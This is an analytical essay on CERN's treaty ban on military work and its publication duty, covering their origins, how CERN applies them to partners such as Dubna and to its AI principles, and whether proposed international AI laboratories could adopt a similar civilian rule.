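# CERN's Ban on Military Work and Whether an International AI Laboratory Could Adopt It

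## What the clause says and why it was written

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it under the CERN Convention, a treaty dated 1 July 1953 that came into force on 29 September 1954. CERN builds and runs accelerators, machines that drive particles to very high energies so that physicists can study what matter is made of. It is best known for the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

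The Convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results. The ban is an example of a civil clause, which commits a university or research body to work only for civilian and peaceful purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 70 German universities and research institutions with one.

People who want governments to build an AI laboratory together often call it a "CERN for AI". CERN is the standard example of states pooling money for equipment that none of them would buy alone, and of former enemies doing science together in the open. It is less clear whether an AI laboratory could also copy CERN's civilian character, because most AI capabilities are dual use. Knowledge or technology is dual use if it can serve both civilian and military ends, whatever its makers intended. A jet engine is dual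 use even if its designer thought only of airliners.

### The sentence in two languages

One sentence of Article II contains both the military-work clause and the publication duty. Under the first half, the Organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". Under the second half, "the results of its experimental and theoretical work shall be published or otherwise made ...".

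The sentence is the same in the 1953 text, which Britain printed as UK Treaty Series' *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), and in the text as amended in 1971, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Between the two versions, the member states rewrote much of the rest of Article II to make room for further laboratories and larger machines.

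The French wording differs from the English. In his CERN chapter in the volume by Altmann and colleagues, the physicist John Ellis quotes it as "s'abstient de toute activité à fins militaires", and suggests that this is perhaps closer to "refrains from any activity for military purposes". Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* (1953), the Dutch official edition with the French and English treaty texts side by side, has exactly the French words he quotes.

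The English and French texts differ slightly. "Work for military requirements" suggests work done to meet an armed force's need. On a strict reading, it might not cover a CERN group that studied beam weapons out of curiosity, without a request from any ministry. The French text would cover that group, since its activity would have a military purpose regardless of who thought of it. In another respect, the English is broader. "No concern with" can arguably cover other people's military work, such as missile design at a partner institute, whereas the French restricts only what CERN itself does. In practice, CERN has tended towards the broader reading when choosing partners.

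Both language versions are equally authoritative, so neither can be used to correct the other. Both plainly restrict CERN's own research by purpose, barring any that has a military aim.

Neither wording restricts what outsiders later do with CERN's results, and the publication duty guarantees that a weapons laboratory can read them too. The Convention also does not define "military". If a defence ministry offered to pay for pure physics research, or a border force wanted a radiation detector, a lawyer could argue from the text that the work was allowed or that it was banned.

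The Convention also creates no inspector and no duty to report on compliance with the clause. The nearest thing to a check is that CERN's programmes need approval from the Council, the governing body on which each member state has one vote. Article II also limits CERN to a list of permitted activities, essentially high-energy physics and the machines, contacts and training that go with it. That list probably does as much as the ban to keep weapons work out.

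The clause binds CERN but not its member states. France, a founding member, does not breach it by doing nuclear-weapons research in a separate directorate of its atomic energy commission. The openness requirement is similarly one-sided, because CERN must publish its work, but Article III lets a member state withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security.

The clause bars CERN from work for military requirements, but writers often paraphrase it as if it barred any work with military applications. A magnet, a detector or a piece of software can have a military application without being work for a military requirement, and a rule against applications would oblige CERN to predict what every reader of its papers might build. Other paraphrases are too narrow. *The Protest that Never Was*, Hof, Ienna and Turchetti's history of political activism at the laboratory, says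 that the Convention forbade research on atomic weapons, which is true, but the clause covers military work of every kind.

If member states disagree about what the clause means, the Council first tries to settle the dispute. If that fails, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice under Article XI, unless the states concerned agree on another method. The article covers only disputes between states, so employees and outside campaign groups cannot invoke it.

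Changing the clause is harder than interpreting it. Most Council decisions need only a simple majority, but under Article X, every member state must accept an amendment in writing after the Council recommends it. A single government can therefore keep the military-work clause in place against the wishes of all the others. An amendment takes effect thirty days after the last acceptance arrives. Even uncontroversial changes are slow. The Council recommended the last set in December 1967, and they came into force in January 1971.

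### From Florence to the Convention

Kowarski (1961), who directed one of the planning groups, writes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* that atomic energy made the public ready to spend money on physics but also "invited security-mindedness and separatism". Governments would pay for nuclear science and then want to keep it to themselves, which was a problem for the scientists who wanted a European laboratory after the war.

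The decisive public step came in June 1950 at the Florence general conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate from Columbia University and a member of the American delegation, proposed a resolution with the State Department's authorization. It empowered UNESCO to help neighbouring countries set up joint laboratories in fields too expensive for any one of them. The resolution named no field, but according to the historian John Krige in Physics Today (2004), Rabi mentioned physics, biology and computing, with accelerator physics to come first. European physicists took his speech as a sign that the US government would not obstruct them.

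Rabi's model was Brookhaven, a laboratory on Long Island backed by nine universities. Brookhaven would soon have both a large accelerator and a research reactor, and many Europeans assumed that Rabi was proposing both. He strongly opposed including a reactor. Reactors meant atomic power, and he thought that national interest and each government's wish to protect its own nuclear dealings with the United States would break up a joint laboratory.

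Another reason concerned Germany. In an exchange of letters, *CERN's Early History Revisited*, Krige (2005) pointed out that the French were actively promoting a reactor, which would necessarily have excluded Germany. An Allied law had prohibited applied nuclear physics and reactor construction there since April 1946. In August 1948 the American military government even refused scientists in Göttingen a 30 MeV betatron, a modest electron accelerator.

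Yet Rabi named West Germany as a prospective member, though it had only just regained some sovereignty and did not yet belong to UNESCO. Krige connects this with the Schuman Plan of the month before, which proposed to let German coal and steel recover under supranational control. A shared accelerator laboratory would similarly let German physics recover inside an intergovernmental body, where it would be "restricted to nonmilitary research". A ban on military work across the whole laboratory would impose that restriction without singling out the Germans. This is an inference from the circumstances, though, and no document shows that the drafters reasoned this way.

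The ban was added late. In February 1952 European governments concluded a provisional agreement to plan the laboratory, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg signing for West Germany. The agreement, which Kowarski reprints, contains a good deal about fundamental science and the living conditions of mankind, but no ban on military work and no general duty to publish. Both appear in the Convention of July 1953. The Council discussed the drafting in January and March of that year, and a committee worked on the document in Paris until the last week of June.

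It is unclear who proposed the sentence. Drafts survive, including the European Council for Nuclear Research's *Draft Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), in a version dated 22 June. But no minutes or commentary explaining the clause have been found, and neither Kowarski's account nor Krige's article describes any argument over it.

The best circumstantial evidence for why the clause was written comes from Geneva, where the Swiss were nervous that hosting the laboratory would compromise their neutrality. Opponents forced a popular vote. A local history from Meyrin, the commune where CERN stands, records fears of dangerous emissions, of bombing in a future war and, above all, of lost neutrality. Supporters answered that the research would have scientific, not military, aims. On 28 June 1953, three days before the signing, voters rejected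 the initiative against CERN by 16,528 to 7,332. According to Genève internationale's *CERN*, Switzerland signed after receiving assurances that the research would be strictly scientific and that CERN would publish all the results. Those assurances closely match the two halves of the sentence in Article II. Strasser's *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* also argues that the Swiss government tried to "demilitarize" CERN. This evidence doesn't prove that the Swiss wrote the clause, but it shows they had a strong reason to want it.

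François de Rose, the French diplomat who chaired the intergovernmental conference of 1951, explained why the ban on military work and the promise to publish belong together. He recalled in *Origins* (de Rose, 2014) that the military use of science had brought secrecy and cut research centres off from one another, and that CERN's statutes deliberately took the opposite approach. A laboratory with no military work has no military secrets to keep, so it can promise to publish everything.

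### Whose interests an open laboratory served

Krige's article, however, argues that open European research was also useful to the United States, including to its weapons programme. His most direct evidence is 1952 testimony by Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, who told a government commission that some of America's most vital weapons had grown out of open, unclassified research abroad. Waterman listed radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft and penicillin. In a State Department report of May 1950, a panel that included Rabi held that America's strength lay in applying discoveries. It followed that a Europe strong in basic science would supply discoveries for America to apply.

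The timing also mattered. President Truman had backed the hydrogen bomb a few months before the Florence meeting, and Edward Teller, one of the bomb's chief advocates, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work. If those physicists left basic research for the weapons laboratories, it would help the United States to have Europeans continue that research and publish it. Krige adds that an open laboratory would let American visitors learn informally what their colleagues elsewhere, including Soviet ones, could do.

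Communists at the time had a cruder suspicion. Hof and colleagues describe an anonymous pamphlet from 1953 that called the laboratory an American plan to take over science.

In *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, objects to Krige's account. He argues that Rabi's declaration essentially summed up two earlier European initiatives, one by physicists and one by the circle of the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont. Rabi then withdrew because "this was to be a European affair". Schopper also attributes a different motive to Rabi, who he says regarded CERN as a peaceful compensation for the bomb. The evidence is a speech Rabi gave at CERN in 1984, in which he said that the bomb's existence had a large part in making the laboratory possible, and that it was important to keep people of such ability "occupied fulfilling the ideals of science".

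The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Schopper mostly disputes credit and motive, and does not deny that American weapons science could gain from open European physics. Krige replied that credit was never his subject. Both sides have little evidence about motive. The 1984 speech was given to an audience at CERN, 34 years after Florence. Krige shows convincingly that Washington stood to benefit, but Waterman spoke two years after the event, and Rabi's seat on the State Department panel falls far short of proving that he had weapons in mind when he proposed the laboratory. Krige's case for the German motive is stronger because it explains why Rabi was so firm about the reactor.

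For the military-work clause, the benefit matters more than the motive. If Krige is right about the benefit, Article II never prevented militaries from benefiting from CERN's physics. It kept military work out of the laboratory but made the knowledge available to everyone.

The founders could accept that arrangement easily because they first chose a subject remote from weapons and only then banned military work in it. Shells and Pebbles' *CERN*, a historian's essay on the laboratory's founding, says an accelerator had "little to no direct use for military applications". The member states therefore gave up very little by accepting the ban, and could publish the results without helping anyone build weapons. Had they built the reactor, both the ban and the commitment to publish would have required them to give something up.

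Even so, how far the field was from weapons was a matter of judgement. Krige notes that in the late 1940s high-energy physics had not yet separated from nuclear research in general, and that any mention of physics brought bombs and state secrets to mind. The founders also didn't want the field to be too far from national nuclear work. Kowarski writes that it had to avoid the taboos on uranium fission but be close enough for its successes to have "a beneficial influence on the national pursuits". A member state with a weapons programme could read CERN's papers and hire physicists who had trained there without breaching Article II.

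## How CERN applies the clause to its projects, partners and results

No inspector enforces the military-work clause, so CERN applies it through ordinary decisions about what research to do, whom to work with and how to pass its technology on. It has the most control over its own research programme. An early test came in 1958, when CERN considered moving into nuclear fusion.

### The fusion study group

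Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied it in secret since the early 1950s, chiefly to build weapons. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) describes how the three governments released their basic findings on controlled fusion, the kind that might one day run a power station, for a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958. They made public their work on holding the hot gas in place with magnets, but kept work on igniting fuel with lasers or particle beams classified because it was too close to the physics of the bomb.

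CERN became interested in fusion research because engineers were already leaving two years before its first large accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, was completed. Cornelis Bakker, the director-general, thought he could keep them by starting a programme in plasma physics, the study of the hot ionized gas in which fusion happens. He and John Adams, who was building the accelerator, planned a joint study group with Euratom, the atomic energy community that six European states had just formed.

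CERN's scientific advisers discussed the plan in May. Werner Heisenberg pointed out that plasma physics would need an expensive new machine. The British physicist Patrick Blackett argued that the subject went beyond CERN's remit of basic research and could cause trouble over patents. Bakker answered that no cooperation should stop CERN from being "a completely open institute". Edoardo Amaldi, who chaired the advisers' committee, then argued that the study could leave out practical applications, and the advisers approved it.

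Member states outside Euratom vetoed the plan in the Council in June. Britain was well ahead of the other members in fusion and did not want to share what it knew. A week after the Council's final vote, Britain signed a defence agreement with the United States that restored their nuclear collaboration. The Council accepted the British delegates' proposal for a group that would review the field but do no research of its own, with Euratom present only as an observer. H. L. Verry, who advised the delegation, said privately that others could see this as "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest".

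In the spring of 1959 the group advised against a joint European fusion laboratory. CERN's management then recommended staying out of a field with commercial and strategic significance. CERN's small plasma programme ended in 1960, when its leader left for a Euratom laboratory in Italy.

None of the objections that Hof reports relied on the military-work clause. The management's remark about strategic significance comes closest, but by then the Council had already reduced the project to a survey. Hof gives most weight to national rivalry, and the order of events supports her. Worries about the remit, patents and openness led only to conditions on the study, whereas British opposition removed the research from the project. Keeping CERN out of fusion suited Britain, which had a weapons programme and a national lead to protect. The remit still mattered because it gave British delegates a respectable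 argument. They questioned whether fusion fell within CERN's objectives at all, which was easier to say in public than that they wanted to protect their country's lead.

Control over projects was looser two decades later. In the 1970s, with Adams now director-general, some CERN staff explored whether accelerator beams could ignite fusion fuel, an approach that governments had only partly declassified. Two of the laboratory's senior accelerator experts, Kjell Johnsen and Cornelis Zilverschoon, took part in a Euratom study group that started work on the subject in 1977. *La quadrature du CERN*, a critical history of the laboratory, used this work to argue that the Convention was flexible enough to allow applied as well as basic research.

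The critics' example shows a limit of a ban that depends on purpose. Physicists who study beam-driven fusion to produce electricity have no military purpose, so the clause permits their work, even if a weapons designer would find the results useful. Hof does not report that anyone at CERN did weapons work, and the example does not show that anyone did.

### Partners with military work

About 12,000 outside scientists from more than 100 countries do most of the research at CERN. John Ellis writes in his chapter for Altmann and colleagues that most of them work for institutes in the member states, which have accepted the Convention. CERN's cooperation agreements with other countries allow the results to be used only for nonmilitary purposes, and the memoranda for individual experiments and accelerator projects contain similar wording.

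These agreements go further than Article II, which does not restrict outsiders. But CERN publishes the results, so a partner institute is promising not to use for military purposes papers that any weapons laboratory can download. The promise probably matters more for what physicists learn by working at CERN and never write down, such as how to build and run the equipment.

CERN also turns some institutes away because of their military work. Ellis once travelled with a director-general to meet a research group that hoped to collaborate, but the meeting broke up soon after the hosts mentioned that they worked on military lasers. Another institute approached CERN, but the discussion ended when CERN's background checks found that the institute worked on ballistic missiles.

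An institute that does some military research can still collaborate with CERN if it keeps that research physically separate. Ellis writes that CERN works with several establishments, some of them in member states, where a fence across the campus separates the military groups from the civilian ones. Only the civilian groups may collaborate with CERN. Without an exception like this, CERN would have to refuse many large national laboratories. The drawback is that CERN judges the group rather than the whole institute. Groups on both sides of the fence may still share an employer, and a physicist can take a job on the other side.

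CERN has less control over individuals. It counts visiting researchers as personnel and expects them to follow its code of conduct, including its peaceful mission. Ellis concedes that monitoring whether they all do so is difficult.

All of this evidence comes from one insider, Ellis. He names no institute, country or date, so nobody can check his two stories, and he tells them in a paper that argues for keeping military research out of civilian laboratories. He believes that CERN has always applied the rule strictly, but its refusals cannot show how many military partners it failed to notice. The military work was easy to find in both cases, since one group volunteered the information and a background check uncovered the other's work. An institute that hid its military work well would probably have passed.

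### Russia and Dubna

CERN's longest partnership with an institute close to a weapons establishment is with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. The Soviet Union and ten other socialist countries founded JINR in 1956 as an eastern counterpart to CERN. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto) traces JINR's origins to a proposal from the Soviet ministry responsible for atomic weapons. JINR's site included formerly classified military facilities.

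CERN nevertheless began exchanging staff with Dubna in 1960, and in 1968 it shipped equipment to another Soviet accelerator laboratory, at Serpukhov. Western export controls were the obstacle to those shipments. European governments approved the export of their components, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar equipment. This history suggests that CERN has looked at what a partner's physicists do now and has asked little about their institute's origins or funding. It does not prove that CERN broke its own rule, since a laboratory with a military past may do purely civilian work.

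Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended most of the Russian partnerships. The Council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks and barred new collaborations with the country. It later decided to let the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire (CERN, 2023). The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024.

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, several hundred of them from JINR, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). About 90 scientists could stay because they found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States. CERN and its partners had to replace Russian contributions worth 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments, and another 50 million for upgrades.

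In June 2022, the Council announced that it intended to end the agreement with Russia. The resolution, CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), cites the military-work clause in its opening recitals, but the Council's stated reason was the invasion, which it held to be contrary to the organization's values. The Council had also condemned Russian institutes for statements supporting the war. The resolution does not accuse any institute of military research.

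Article II would have been a weak basis for the decision anyway, because it binds CERN and not governments.

JINR's agreement with CERN remained in force. The resolution of the same date on CERN's cooperation with JINR cites Article II in the same words and notes that the Russian government provides most of the institute's money, but it promised only a review. In June 2024 the Council voted on whether to exclude JINR, and the proposal fell short of the required two-thirds majority. According to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*, many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion. Existing joint work may continue, but CERN and JINR may not start new projects, and only scientists who were already involved may take part. Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 'deeply embedded' in Russia's military efforts* (2026) reported that 321 JINR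 scientists were associated with CERN.

Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the CERN Council, objected that some of the research in Dubna has military as well as civilian uses. A CERN spokesman replied in general terms that all of CERN's collaborations are peaceful and that relations with Dubna's Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) were now symbolic.

The most detailed case against JINR comes from Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist who works on one of CERN's experiments. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026) draws largely on JINR's own research plans and reports. Raduga, a design bureau whose cruise missiles Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities, is across the Volga from the institute. Hryn'ova documents a joint board on which the managers of JINR, Raduga and other arms makers have coordinated investment in the town since the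 early 1990s. She also cites a 2023 JINR document for a drone-engine project with the Russian conglomerate AFK Sistema. JINR's charter, like CERN's Convention, commits it to peaceful research, but Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025. JINR's spokesman told Physics World that nobody in its administration could comment.

Hryn'ova also argues that JINR's help with training, research and infrastructure made rapid improvements in Russian missiles and bombs possible. That is much harder to establish than the links themselves, because trained engineers and a well-equipped town also serve civilian employers. The drone engines are the item on her list that is hardest to reconcile with CERN's partner rule. If CERN ended talks with one institute because it worked on missiles, it would be hard to justify keeping a partner that develops engines for military drones. But the engines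 may be civilian, or the group working on them may be separate from the physicists who come to CERN. CERN's general reply to Grynyov did not settle either point.

### Contracts and publications

CERN has added its own restriction on technology that it passes on under contract. Its *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) includes the principle "No knowledge transfer for military applications". The policy defines knowledge transfer as deliberately passing technology to users outside particle physics, or to industry, under a formal written agreement.

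The principle is stricter than the Convention because it covers applications. A ban on military applications is workable for licences, though not for physics papers, because CERN knows which company is applying for a licence and can find out why.

CERN owns its technology, so it can license it on its own terms, which prohibit military use. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* says, "A mere publication of a technology cannot prohibit such use, but a contract can." Staff who develop something useful are supposed to tell the knowledge transfer group before they make it public. The group then decides how to protect it and tells the inventor within four weeks whether CERN will seek a patent. Staff reported 91 technologies this way in 2016.

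CERN already accepts short delays in publication, but it does so to secure patents, not to keep knowledge from armed forces. Where earning money from a technology conflicts with spreading it widely, the policy gives priority to spreading it. A contract binds the company that signs it, but CERN still has to discover any breach, and whether the ban on military use also applies to the company's customers depends on how CERN drafts the licence.

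Open-source software falls on the publication side, even though it comes with a written licence. CERN's policy defines open source by the principles of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Those principles do not allow a licence to exclude any field of use, so an arms manufacturer can use CERN's open-source code on the same terms as a hospital. Ellis writes that CERN has recently extended its commitment to openness to software and hardware designs. When CERN releases a technology in this way, it gives up the power to prohibit its military use.

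The ban and the publication duty coexist at CERN because they mostly apply to different things. CERN publishes its physics and lets anyone use it. It prohibits military use only of the technology it licenses by contract, a small part of what it produces.

Nuclear materials are easier to control than either. CERN holds some thorium, uranium and plutonium for its experiments. Its Nuclear Safeguards Policy aims to prevent their diversion to weapons and allows their use "for peaceful purposes only, in accordance with its founding Convention". CERN employs a controller, accountants and custodians to keep track of the materials. The non-proliferation treaties bind states and not CERN directly, so CERN helps the French and Swiss authorities meet their obligations. This is the one area where CERN physically checks that something stays in civilian use. It can do so because plutonium is kept in a known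 place in a known quantity, and publishing the results of an experiment does not transfer any of it to others.

### AI at CERN

CERN extended the ban to AI in November 2025, in a set of general principles. The ninth is that "Any use of AI at CERN must be for non-military purposes only." The principles cover developing AI as well as using it, and they bind CERN, its personnel and anyone who uses its computing facilities. A visiting physicist who trained a targeting system on CERN's computers would break the rule. But the principle applies to AI "at CERN", and a company that downloaded a model developed there and used its own computers to adapt it for a drone would not be using AI at CERN.

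In its AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, CERN favours publishing software and datasets as open source, while protecting critical assets and data. It also intends to work with industrial partners and to turn AI developed for physics into products for industry. The strategy does not mention military use.

On 15 October 2026 CERN signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that develops large AI models. They want to build a "Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated proton collisions, that could identify particles, flag unexpected signals and help to design detectors. The announcement does not mention military use of the model or military work by Mistral. It lists the company's customers as enterprises, public institutions and "advanced industries", which may or may not include armed forces and arms makers.

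The practice that Ellis describes would require CERN to find out whether Mistral does defence work. If it does, CERN would have to decline the partnership or insist on a separate team for the physics model, the equivalent of a fence. That separation would be harder to achieve inside an AI company than across a campus. Even if Mistral assigned different engineers to CERN and to a defence customer, both teams would probably draw on the same training software and experience of what works.

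CERN could still prohibit military use of the model in an agreement that follows the statement of intent, as it does in its licences. The prohibition would lose most of its effect if the partners then published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it. That is a real possibility, since Mistral specializes in models with open weights and CERN's chief information officer wants the results to "serve the whole physics community and be shared".

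A model that reconstructs particle collisions is unlikely to be of much direct use to an army, but what Mistral learns about training models on vast amounts of sensor data could be more useful. Under CERN's 2020 policy, the results of joint development should normally belong to the partner that produces them, so CERN would need to negotiate specific terms to keep Mistral from using its own results in defence work.

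## What proposals for an international AI laboratory say about military work

Most people who call for a "CERN for AI" want CERN's scale and pooled money, and give little attention to its ban on military work. CERN already had that ban, so it could extend it to AI in one line of policy. The founders of a new AI laboratory would first have to decide what its rule on military work should be.

The main exception is Miles Brundage, former head of policy research at OpenAI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he defines a CERN for AI as shared infrastructure "for civilian rather than military purposes".

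Other proposals address different problems. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to build AI that can compete with American models. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by its researchers Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, makes the case for this, and the Centre's *Building CERN for AI*, published early in 2025, sets out an institutional design. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* for a research centre that copies CERN's treaty and public funding.

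Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, reviewed proposals for a laboratory that would study AI safety. Some supporters of these proposals do not want the laboratory to build its own models. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician in Montreal, wants public AI systems for academic research. He published *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* in September 2026, soon after OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

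| Proposal | Members | What it would build | Openness | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage | A growing coalition of countries and companies | AI well beyond human level, after work on security and safety | Some results and weaker models; the strongest weights stay secret | Outside the project, but he has doubts |
| Centre for Future Generations | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; partial members later | Trustworthy general-purpose models, applications and hardware | Open source at first, then less as models become more dangerous | No ban; sensitive dual-use work in a secure tier |
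| Chatham House (proposals it reviewed) | An international coalition | Safety research, tests and tools | Open research, within limits set by companies' secrets | No mention |
| Hoos and Irgens | EU states and like-minded countries | One large research centre | No mention of a duty to publish | No mention |
| Koukoulopoulos | Would build on ties between the EU and Canada | Public AI systems for scientists | Free basic access for researchers | Argues from the needs of science; wants protection for classified data |

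### Civilian but not open

Brundage adopts Article II's ban on military work but much less of its commitment to making results public. He would want the laboratory to reach the highest of five levels of protection against the theft of model weights before it pushed AI far beyond human ability. He would also test dividing its technical secrets among the staff, so that a single leak could not give a rival the whole method.

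Brundage does not want the project to be secret. The laboratory would publish some scientific results along the way, let outside researchers study its models under controlled conditions, and later distribute weaker versions. But it would keep far more secret than CERN does. CERN's ban on military work made openness easy there, whereas Brundage's laboratory would have secrets even if its aims were purely civilian, because a thief could misuse a powerful model.

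He is also unsure about the ban and calls military use "one of the hardest parts" of his plan. He says the laboratory could exclude military work while governments negotiate separate arms-control agreements for less advanced AI. Or it could develop defensive military technology and spread it around the world, so that nobody gains an advantage in attack. The second option would abandon the civilian rule, and it assumes that people can tell defensive AI from offensive AI.

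Brundage also suggests that the National Security Agency, the signals-intelligence agency within the US Department of Defense, might regularly test the laboratory's defences. This help might serve a civilian purpose, but other members would want to know what the agency learned while breaking in. Brundage recognizes the risk that the national security state could capture the project, or seem to, but sees no better way to make it truly secure.

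### Scale and money without the ban

The Centre for Future Generations would keep dual-use work secure instead of excluding it. Most research would take place in an open lower tier. The upper tier would hold models that exceed a danger threshold, a unit that assesses AI risks, and some "defensive technology" programmes. Examples from Juijn and colleagues include automated cybersecurity, flagging disinformation and gathering intelligence. In its later design, the Centre acknowledges that advances in cybersecurity could also help attackers, so it would give such research to in-house teams with very few outside partners.

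Much of this could be civilian, since hospitals and power companies need cybersecurity too. CERN's rule is harder to reconcile with intelligence gathering, or with the argument by Juijn and colleagues that AI offers new solutions for the EU's common defence policy. Both reports also take DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, as a model.

The design restricts who gets access more than what they do with it. Full members would vote and could use the upper tier, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work. Companies with worrying ties to untrusted governments could lose access. The design would not exclude a full member's defence ministry.

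The laboratory would share its models less openly as they improved. It would first release them as open source, then license the weights of riskier models to approved companies, and finally keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and answer customers' queries there.

Hoos and Irgens follow CERN's constitution more closely. They want a treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, and stable public money. They attribute CERN's success to six features, but the ban on military work and the duty to publish are not among them. They describe CERN's founding as an effort to master nuclear physics and atomic technology for the sake of sovereignty, although the founders left reactors out of its work. A laboratory built for sovereignty would have little reason to refuse to work for its members' armed forces.

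The safety laboratories that Chatham House reviewed could probably accept a ban more easily, because much of their work would be testing other people's models. Openness would be harder for them, because companies would have to let the staff study, and perhaps copy, models whose details they want to keep private. Here too, military work would not be the reason for secrecy.

Koukoulopoulos gives four reasons for a public system, and none concerns military use. He worries about confidentiality, companies' incentives and unequal access to the best models. But he notes that research can involve "sensitive, proprietary or even classified data", and wants systems that can protect it. Classified data often comes from defence or intelligence services, so a civilian-only rule might exclude some of the users he has in mind.

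### The argument at DESY

The best recent evidence on whether a laboratory like CERN can keep a ban on military work comes from DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg. Its mission statement commits its research to civil and peaceful purposes. In June 2024, the directorate opened a discussion on whether this commitment was still appropriate. Hannes Jung, a scientist who opposes the change, wrote for IMI, a German group critical of militarization, that the directorate had proposed removing the word "civil" and allowing military research. The word matters because a defence ministry can describe deterrence as peaceful but not as civil.

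Opponents at DESY protested and started a petition. Jung's slides for a discussion on 4 July, *Opening DESY for military research* (2024), link to the German and European policy papers behind the debate. In May 2025, Altmann and colleagues still listed DESY among the institutions with a civilian commitment.

In their volume, the DESY physicist Alexander Glazov argues for keeping the civilian rule. His first argument is that foreign partners would stop paying for a laboratory that did military research. Russia contributed about 27% of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates, which shows that a civilian laboratory can attract money from a rival. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, DESY banned joint publications with Russian and Belarusian institutions. A civilian rule may help rivals start a joint project, but it cannot keep them working together during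 a war.

Brundage argues that governments also have a military reason to join. If the shared laboratory held a growing share of the world's AI capacity, each country would have less to fear from its rivals' military AI and could spend less on its own. This would work only if the rivals put their best people and computers into the laboratory. A government that joined while running a secret programme would gain the most, and Brundage worries that it could use its vote to slow the others down.

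Glazov also argues that many physicists chose fundamental research because it was not military, and that some might leave if that changed. The protests at DESY support this, but it is less clear that AI researchers would choose an employer for the same reason. Juijn and colleagues think academics have moved to AI companies largely because they want to test their ideas on bigger computers. A civilian rule might attract some of them, but probably not to a laboratory without enough chips.

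He also warns that military research would attract cyberattacks and could make DESY, which is in the middle of a large city, a legitimate target in wartime. The warning about wartime attack would apply equally to an AI laboratory, but the one about cyberattacks is weaker there because the laboratory's models would be worth stealing whatever their purpose. Juijn and colleagues expect a multi-billion-euro laboratory to face attackers able to spend $1 million to $10 million on an operation, and their estimate does not depend on the laboratory doing military work.

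### Europe's move towards dual use

Governments already regard AI as a military asset, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they would accept a civilian rule. Altmann and colleagues write that the European Commission's ReArm Europe plan of March 2025 emphasized AI, quantum computing and cyber warfare for both offensive and defensive purposes. Chatham House notes that most leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which are arguably in a technological arms race. To keep a joint AI laboratory civilian, those two governments would have to give up far more than CERN's founders did.

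EU research funding has also moved away from a strict civilian rule. The law that created Horizon Europe, the research programme for 2021 to 2027, limited the programme's ordinary grants to civil applications. In January 2024, the Commission published a white paper on options for supporting dual-use research, one of which was to lift that limit in parts of the next programme. In the 2025 plan, the Commission said that the European Innovation Council, which Horizon Europe funds, would invest in dual-use technologies.

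RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is part of the European Commission's strategy for AI in science. The Commission has described its AI initiatives as "akin to a CERN for AI". Hoos and Irgens reject the comparison and call the science plan largely a bundle of Horizon Europe calls for proposals. The Lisbon Council (2026), a think tank, wants RAISE to harmonize work across Europe's shared data collections, which is closer to coordination than to running a laboratory. If RAISE depends on Horizon Europe for funding, that programme's rules determine whether it stays civilian. The EU rewrites those rules for each long-term budget, whereas a single CERN member state can block any change to CERN's ban on military work.

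National commitments can weaken quickly, as they have in Germany. Brosius, Ossenkopf-Okada and Scheffran (2026), in *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung*, report that the research ministry questioned civil clauses in a 2024 position paper and called for closer cooperation between civilian and military research. That same year, Bavaria passed a law banning such clauses. In the 2025 coalition agreement, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2025), the governing parties promise to remove obstacles to dual-use research.

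The University of Kassel's clause committed its research and teaching exclusively to peaceful goals. The campaign group Zivile Universität Kassel said that the senate planned to vote on 4 November 2026 on a text that would allow military research. A week later, *German university calls in police to suppress protests against lifting ban* (2026), a Trotskyist account on the World Socialist Web Site that is hostile to the change, reported that the university had abolished the clause. In Bremen, two opposition parties want to repeal the state's civil clause, as does the Green senator who first had it written into law (Böhm, *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, 2026).

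Part of the pressure is financial. Brosius and colleagues, who want to keep the clauses, estimate that German universities get about 28% of their funding from outside grants. Many researchers have temporary jobs that depend on winning the next grant, so defence money can change what they study. An international laboratory with long-term treaty funding would face less of this pressure.

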